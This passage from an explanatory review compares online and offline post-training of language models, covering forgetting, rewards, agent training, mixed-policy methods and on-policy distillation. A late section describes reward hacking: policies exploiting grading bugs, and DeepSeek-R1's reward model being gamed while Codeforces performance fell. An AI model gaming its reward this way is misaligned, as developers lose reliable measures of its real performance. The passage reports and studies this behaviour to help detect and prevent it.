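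The dispute is partly about what counts as new. Online training appears to work mainly by making solutions the model can already reach more likely. But once the model performs the individual steps reliably, it can routinely succeed at combinations of them that almost never worked before, and "sharpening" understates that change. The model still needs an occasional success to start from, and supervised data is often the most efficient way to provide one.

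### Forgetting other tasks

Online training can make a model forget rare solutions to the problems it trains on, but it seems to protect the model's other skills better than supervised training does. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old skills while a network learns new ones.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They compared GRPO, without a KL penalty, with SFT on correct answers, which came from DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. A lower learning rate usually reduces both forgetting and learning, so they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best tradeoffs each method achieved. As the new skill improved, scores on the unrelated benchmarks hardly changed with GRPO but fell substantially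 with SFT, most sharply when the new skill was mathematics. SFT showed the same tradeoff in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

The researchers then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting whatever the training method. The best was the KL divergence from the original model $\pi_0$ to the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\big]$$

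Forward KL divergence averages over the original model's answers, while the usual KL penalty averages over the trained model's. It grows when the trained model becomes very unlikely to give answers that the original gave. Engineers can measure it without testing any old skills, which is useful because nobody can list every skill a language model has.

Most of the detailed evidence comes from a toy experiment. A small network learned to classify pictures of clothing and handwritten digits, and was then trained only to say whether a digit was even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even picture, so many different policies were perfectly accurate. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting on the clothing task ($R^2 = 0.96$), while the size of the weight changes explained between 34% and 58%. For the language models, KL divergence explained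 71%.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the claim that reinforcement learning changes only a small fraction of a model's weights, which Lu and colleagues use as part of their case for offline training. In these tests, few weights changed because many updates were too small for the BF16 number format to record and were rounded away. The same training in a more precise format changed weights throughout the network, with identical performance.

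### Fresh answers or wrong answers

Two differences between GRPO and SFT could explain the gap. GRPO trains on the policy's own answers, and it lowers the probability of wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these differences separately on the chemistry task with two more methods. One samples from the current policy and learns only from the correct answers. The other, SimPO, is an offline method similar to DPO that learns from fixed pairs of correct and wrong answers. The first behaved like GRPO and SimPO behaved like SFT, so the protection of old skills did not come from learning from wrong answers. But the fixed answers came from other models, so it is unclear whether the harm came from using answers generated before training or from using another model's answers.

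Their theory explains why training on the policy's own answers helps. Suppose a model gives three correct answers to a prompt with probabilities of 30%, 15% and 5%, and is wrong the rest of the time. Dropping the wrong answers and rescaling gives 60%, 30% and 10%. This is the perfectly accurate policy closest to the original, with a KL divergence from it of $\log 2 = 0.69$. An SFT dataset from another model might contain only the third answer. A model trained fully on that answer would be just as accurate, but its divergence from the original would be $\log 20 = 3.0$.

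Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy gradients with right-or-wrong rewards converge to the accurate policy closest to the starting model, under assumptions that neural networks don't generally meet. The proof also measures closeness by KL divergence in its usual direction, whereas the other direction predicted forgetting best. In real runs, common solutions tend to crowd out rare ones, so online training doesn't behave exactly as the proof describes.

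In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which accepts images as well as text, on seven tasks in a row. By the end, accuracy had fallen from each task's best level by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 with GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, SFT lowered the score from 47.5% to 30.6%, while the score after GRPO was 48.3%. The model learned some tasks better with SFT, reaching 62.2% on questions about medical images, compared with 41.3% with GRPO. SFT also used a learning rate ten times as high, which may have increased forgetting. That difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap, given the wide range of settings in *RL's Razor*.

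Lai and colleagues attribute GRPO's lower forgetting to selective updates. GRPO doesn't update the model on questions that are far too hard, whereas SFT trains it toward the reference answer on every question. One of their results fits this explanation poorly. When they removed the questions the model couldn't answer before training on each task, average forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points, even though those questions should have had little effect.

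Of the two rival papers, *RL's Razor* describes this account as a claim about negative examples, and *Retaining by Doing* describes it as a claim about how GRPO computes advantages. Their experiments count against those versions but are weaker evidence against selective updates as an explanation, because a method that learns only from correct answers also makes no update when every answer is wrong.

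Lai and colleagues agree with both papers that the KL penalty is not the main cause. Removing it hardly changed accuracy on the seven tasks, though training became unstable and needed several restarts.

### Why data from the starting model is not enough

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) tested whether offline data works if it comes from the model itself. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks, instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, then measured the other two as well as mathematics and safety. In the table, the first number is the change on the trained task and the second is the average change on the others, both in percentage points. The SFT answers came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

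| Model | Training | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | +25.2, −27.8 | +11.1, −38.5 | +25.5, −36.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GRPO | +18.4, −3.4 | +14.6, +0.2 | +60.4, +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SFT | +24.2, −5.6 | +9.4, −14.6 | +10.4, −29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | +17.0, −0.2 | +8.4, −0.2 | +29.2, +0.3 |

These results are surprising because reinforcement learning is mode-seeking, which might be expected to make it abandon old behavior faster than SFT does. Chen, Razin and colleagues explored this with bell curves, using one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task. When the policy had a single peak, it had to leave the old position to reach the new one, and reinforcement learning forgot slightly more, losing 70% of the overlap with the old peak compared with 64% for SFT. When the policy had two peaks, reinforcement learning moved the spare one to the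 new task and left the other almost untouched. SFT stretched the spare peak and drew probability away from the old one, reducing the overlap by 12%. A language model with many skills probably resembles the second case more. However, reinforcement learning also began to forget when the new task was far from anything the policy already did.

Self-SFT is the most useful comparison for offline training. The starting model writes five answers per prompt and trains on the correct ones, yet this caused severe forgetting. When the smallest Llama model was trained on MMLU, its performance on the other tasks fell by 34.6 points with Self-SFT, 28.9 with SFT on the larger model's answers, and 0.3 with GRPO. This also suggests that selective updates don't fully explain why GRPO causes less forgetting, since Self-SFT leaves out every question the model never answered correctly.

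SFT caused little or no forgetting when the current policy wrote new answers at the start of each pass, and it matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT. If these runs also used five answers per prompt, a pass would have lasted up to about 500 updates, so some answers could be quite old by the time they were used. The first pass uses the same kind of data as Self-SFT, so unless other settings differed, much of Self-SFT's forgetting must come from training repeatedly on the same answers.

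### What a better offline dataset would need

Offline training can cause even less forgetting than online training, at least in the toy experiment. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the perfectly accurate labels that stay closest to the original network and used them for SFT. This gave the best tradeoff between learning and forgetting that they observed, ahead of reinforcement learning. SFT on labels from a network trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's tradeoff. In this setting, the distribution a network learned mattered more than the algorithm used to train it.

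Self-SFT shows why this is hard to reproduce with language models. Like the ideal labels in the toy experiment, its data come from the original model's distribution over correct answers. A digit has only ten possible labels, so a modest sample represents the distribution well. But a mathematics problem has so many correct solutions that five are a tiny sample, and training on those five repeatedly can make a model favor them far more than it should. Chen, Razin and colleagues measured the resulting drift. On MMLU, the smallest Llama model's KL divergence was 39.3 after Self-SFT and 4.1 after GRPO.

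Their measurements also suggest that KL divergence predicts forgetting less well than *RL's Razor* implies. Across two small models, three tasks and three training methods, its correlation with forgetting was 0.52, which accounts for only about 27% of the variation. This may be partly because the values aren't comparable between tasks. GRPO on Countdown had a divergence of 70.6 with no forgetting, while a divergence of 39.3 went with severe forgetting on MMLU.

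Answers from an online run make a better fixed dataset. When Chen, Razin and colleagues used SFT to train a new model on the answers that GRPO had generated during training, it learned slightly less than the GRPO model and forgot only slightly more.

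## Which rewards, data and tasks each approach can use

Fixed datasets made from an online run's answers work well, but making them requires an online run. The online run needs a reward that can score any new answer quickly and, for tasks with tools, an environment that the policy can use repeatedly. Offline training needs only recorded answers and some judgment of how good each one was.

### Rewards and environments

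Competition programming suits online training well. During R1-Zero's training, a compiler and test cases could score any program the policy wrote, however unusual. *DeepSeek-R1* contrasts such tasks with writing, for which a reliable automatic reward is hard to build. DeepSeek had human annotators create supervised data for tasks without a reliable reward.

People can't rate every answer in an online run the way a compiler can check code. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers, and rating them at one minute each would take one person about 44 years of full-time work. Researchers therefore usually use a fixed set of human ratings, either training on them directly, as in DPO, or using them to train a reward model. For example, people chose the better of two summaries once for the forum data used in several of the experiments above, and researchers have since trained many policies on those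 choices.

Some environments are too slow or risky for repeated trials. If training takes 40,000 one-hour rollouts, a thousand copies of a simulator could finish them in 40 hours, but a single laboratory instrument would need more than four and a half years. In a live system, such as a hospital's booking software, an untrained policy's mistakes could also harm people. Training on logs avoids these trials, but logs only contain the results of actions that someone took, and developers still have to test the finished policy before they rely on it.

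### When the goal changes

If developers change what they want from a model, they can often rescore old rollouts. A program can check stored answers against a new rule in minutes, but human preferences are harder to update because someone has to compare the answers again. In the ILQL experiments, the researchers changed the reward to penalize yes-or-no questions and trained on the same dialogues. This could work only because the dialogues also contained other kinds of questions.

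Rescoring a dataset can't add behavior that is missing from it. Suppose a dataset has eight answers to each of 5,000 problems, and the developers now want correct solutions of under 500 words. If the model that wrote the answers produced such solutions 1% of the time, about 390 problems will have at least one. If it produced them 0.01% of the time, only about four will. An online run also starts with few examples, but it produces more as the policy improves.

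After R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning, DeepSeek added a reward to R1's training equal to the share of words in the target language. In a test on a seven-billion-parameter model, the reasoning increasingly mixed languages without this reward, but its language stayed consistent when the reward was used. The reward hardly changed mathematics scores and slightly lowered coding scores.

### Long agent tasks

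Agent tasks make these requirements harder to meet because one rollout may include dozens of tool calls. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models to plan trips within a budget and other constraints. They chose the TravelPlanner test because its flight, hotel and restaurant searches run on a local database, so they are fast and free.

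A stronger model first attempted 5,000 synthetic requests, and the researchers kept 1,198 successful rollouts for supervised fine-tuning. They then ran GRPO on 1,000 other requests, with eight rollouts per request and five passes, for a total of 40,000 rollouts. If these averaged 9.2 tool calls each, as the stronger model's successful rollouts did, GRPO training involved about 370,000 calls, which could be expensive with a paid search service.

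The seven-billion-parameter model produced a fully acceptable plan for 0.1% of test requests before training, 19.7% after SFT and 62.8% after GRPO. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 6.9% after SFT to 34.9% after GRPO. This is strong evidence that online training can greatly improve a model after a small offline stage. But offline training may not have reached its limit, because the researchers deliberately kept the SFT dataset small and did not try DPO or another offline method on a larger set of rollouts.

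The reward also affected how well the training carried over to other tasks. The model that scored 62.8% on trip planning was trained with a reward that gave partial credit for each constraint. It averaged 36.7% on seven sets of factual questions, compared with 41.9% after SFT alone. A model trained with a reward that gave credit only for satisfying whole groups of constraints scored 58.9% on trip planning and 42.9% on the questions. The researchers also made tools fail at random and found that this could noticeably weaken the agents.

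Most other developers in 2026 also started with supervised training and then trained online. DeepSeek did this for its specialist agent models, while Databricks used two or three rounds of fresh rollouts for its search agents. OffSeeker, which learned from stored rollouts through DPO, is the main exception among the agents described here.

### Adding a stronger model's solutions

In online training, a policy learns little from problems it never solves, while a fixed dataset can include solutions from a stronger model. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) combined online training with such solutions in LUFFY, the method introduced in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*. For each problem, LUFFY uses a group of seven answers from the policy and one correct solution from DeepSeek-R1.

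If R1's solution is correct and all seven of the policy's answers are wrong, the average reward is 1/8. LUFFY doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so R1's solution gets an advantage of +0.875 and each wrong answer gets −0.125. If six of the seven are correct, the average is 7/8 and R1's solution gets only +0.125. The policy therefore imitates R1 most on problems the policy can't solve, and imitates R1 less as it improves.

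The importance ratio causes a difficulty. Yan and colleagues treat R1's probability for each of its tokens as 1, which avoids having to compute it, so the ratio equals the policy's own probability. A token with a probability of 0.5 then has 50 times as much weight as one with a probability of 0.01, although the unlikely token may be the step the policy needs to learn. LUFFY replaces the ratio $\pi$ with $\pi/(\pi + 0.1)$, which changes a token's weight in the gradient from $\pi$ to

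$$\frac{0.1\,\pi}{(\pi + 0.1)^2}$$

The weights become 0.139 for the likely token and 0.083 for the unlikely one. Without this change, the method learned quickly at first but ended at about the same level as ordinary online training.

On the harder of two problem sets, Llama-3.1-8B's reward fell to zero with ordinary online training but rose steadily with LUFFY. Yan and colleagues also reported that LUFFY did better than SFT followed by online training. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced this result to faulty software. To save GPU memory, the SFT program computed gradients in several small batches before each update, but a bug passed only the first batch's gradients to the optimizer. A second bug gave the wrong weight to answers of different lengths. The table compares average scores on six mathematics benchmarks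 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Training | Yan and colleagues | Limozin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Online only | 45.5 | Not reported |
| SFT only | 44.1 | 52.2 |
| SFT, then online | 48.2 | 57.0 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 46.3 |

With the bugs fixed, SFT alone beat LUFFY, and SFT followed by only 50 updates of online training reached 55.6 with a little over half of LUFFY's compute. The difference was larger on Llama-3.1-8B, where SFT followed by online training averaged 43.7 and LUFFY 14.4. The first bug, which caused most of the drop in scores, affected only SFT, so it doesn't explain LUFFY's lead over online training alone. But that lead is uncertain too, because the rerun of LUFFY used a single random seed and scored only slightly above Yan and colleagues' online result.

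The simpler sequence now looks like the better choice for developers who have many good solutions from a stronger model, at least in mathematics. Limozin and colleagues did not test LUFFY after a proper SFT stage, and they acknowledge that it might still help there.

A smaller set of old solutions may need a different method. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) sampled the starting model on a set of very hard problems until they had one correct solution to each. SFT on these solutions made the policy's outputs less varied, and its pass@64 fell after about 100 updates of later online training. Their method, PrefixRL, instead adds the opening of a stored solution to the problem and lets the policy write the rest. It trains the policy only on the part the policy writes, so the policy never has to imitate text it would be unlikely to produce.

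The policy rarely solved a problem until the opening of a solution it was given included a key idea, such as a useful lemma. Its success rate then rose sharply. Training on problems with these openings also helped the policy solve the original problems without them. PrefixRL needed half as much compute as SFT followed by online training to reach the same training reward, including the compute used to find the solutions, and its final reward was about three times as high.

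### On-policy distillation

A stronger teacher model can also score each token of the student's answers instead of writing answers itself, as in the on-policy distillation stage of DeepSeek-V4. This works for tasks without a verifier or a reward model, and scoring can begin before the answer is complete. But developers need the teacher's token probabilities, which a service that returns only text does not provide.

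Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, describes a student model that treats a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The teacher model's scores penalize the words that begin the mistaken approach but not the wrong final answer, because that answer is predictable from the preceding text. A verifier would have given the whole response a single score of zero.

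This detailed feedback can save a lot of compute. The article cites results from Alibaba's Qwen3 project, in which a student model started at 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised this score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours. In Thinking Machines Lab's own test, a student model improved from 60% to 70% in about 150 updates. The company estimates that further SFT would have needed 9 to 30 times as much compute to reach 70%, but this estimate extrapolates an earlier trend to two million examples.

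These savings depend on having a good teacher, and someone may have had to train that teacher with reinforcement learning. In another test, Thinking Machines Lab trained a model online and then distilled the result back into the starting model. Distillation needed about a seventh to a tenth as many updates as the online training, because the student didn't have to find the successful strategy itself.

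The method can work with very few prompts. A student trained on 5,120 of its own answers to a single mathematics question came close to its teacher's AIME score. An earlier version of the model can also serve as the teacher to restore lost skills, as in GLM-5's training. Training Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat data raised its score on questions about the company from 18% to 36%, but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original model then raised instruction following to 83% and the score on company questions to 41%.

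A teacher can be useful when the desired behavior is hard to express as a reward. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes an experiment in which a student learned, without a task-specific reward, to reason as briefly as its teacher while keeping its performance. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that Nvidia, like DeepSeek, used more than ten specialist teachers for one model, Nemotron 3 Ultra.

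A higher-scoring model isn't always a better teacher for on-policy distillation. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that success requires the teacher and student to reason in compatible ways, and the teacher to have abilities that the student's earlier training did not cover. Researchers also disagree about why the method works. The teacher scores text that it would not have written itself, and *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* finds a lot of noise in those scores. That study attributes most of the improvement to making the student's unlikely tokens even less likely, rather than to the teacher's guidance.

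### Reward hacking in online training

Online training can teach a model to exploit flaws in a reward that nobody knew about. Suppose one answer in a group of eight gets full marks by exploiting a bug in the grading program, while the other seven fail. GRPO gives that answer an advantage of +2.65, the same as it would give a correct solution that was the only one in its group to pass. The exploit then appears more often, which gives training more chances to reinforce it.

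The appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* describes a case of reward hacking in which the reward from the helpfulness reward model kept rising during training while performance on Codeforces, a set of programming competitions, fell. DeepSeek had built this reward model carefully, using DeepSeek-V3 to judge each of the 66,000 training pairs four times, with the answers in random order, and keeping only pairs with a clear difference in quality. It also kept the lengths of preferred and rejected answers similar overall.

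These precautions were evidently not enough, although the appendix doesn't identify which flaw the policy exploited. The researchers could see the problem because they also tracked a score that the reward model did not influence. To remedy this, they used preference rewards only at the end of training.

Sampling new answers less often may also reduce reward hacking. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) found its fully online method vulnerable to reward hacking and suggests fewer than ten rounds of offline training as a compromise, with new answers sampled for each round. The pauses between rounds would also give developers time to read the answers and correct the reward.

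On-policy distillation avoids the risk that the student will exploit flaws in a separate reward model. Thinking Machines Lab calls the method's reward "unhackable" because a student can score well only by writing what the teacher would be likely to write. But the method doesn't protect against flaws in the teacher. If the teacher learned to exploit a bad reward, the student will learn to do the same.

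### Over-optimization on a fixed dataset

Offline preference training can over-optimize even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the problem in online training by using one reward model as the true standard and training others to imitate it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in DPO and two similar offline methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia models of three sizes on the forum summaries, with seven strengths of KL penalty, and used GPT-4 to judge the results.

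Quality rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the reference policy, as in Tang and colleagues' offline runs. With weak KL penalties, the models usually performed best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest model began to over-optimize almost immediately, while the largest was less affected, especially with IPO.

The results fit a formula that Gao and colleagues had found for online training. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data, then quality follows

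$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The formula peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, where its derivative is zero. It returns to its starting value of zero at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. A simple quadratic in $d$ fitted the offline results about as well, so the exact formula matters less than the rise and fall.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) argues that this is a different problem, because DPO overfits its dataset instead of exploiting a reward model. In its experiments, DPO did better than PPO, which severely over-optimized its reward. The causes probably do differ, but repeating the same examples can't explain a decline that begins during the first pass through the data. Song and colleagues' explanation, that probability moves to answers outside the dataset, seems better.

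*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that conservative offline training made reward hacking worse when reasoning models later trained online.

### What inspection can catch

Before training on a fixed dataset, developers can remove private information, correct wrong labels, and check whether people simply preferred longer answers. Fixing such problems can help. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) compared several versions of DPO on about 7,000 preference pairs. The length-corrected win rate was 6.29% for ordinary DPO, 7.04% with an adjustment for wrong labels, and 7.30% with a penalty on length. A correction for over-optimization alone lowered it to 5.50%, while all three together gave 7.61%. These differences are small, so the evidence for any one remedy is weak.

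Reading a sample finds common problems much more reliably than rare ones. A reviewer who reads 300 randomly chosen answers has a 95% chance of seeing a flaw that affects 1% of them, but only a 3% chance of seeing one that affects 0.01%. A program can search the whole dataset, but only for problems that someone already knows to look for.

Developers also can't tell what a policy will learn from acceptable data by inspecting it. Most of the pairs in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment would have looked harmless to a reviewer, yet training on the full set made the models refuse less often. Developers can't rely on the usual training statistics either, because Rafailov and colleagues found that neither DPO's loss nor its accuracy at picking the preferred answer was a good guide to the quality of the summaries the policy wrote. Penalizing length also didn't prevent over-optimization, so removing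 one known bias from training may leave others for the policy to exploit.
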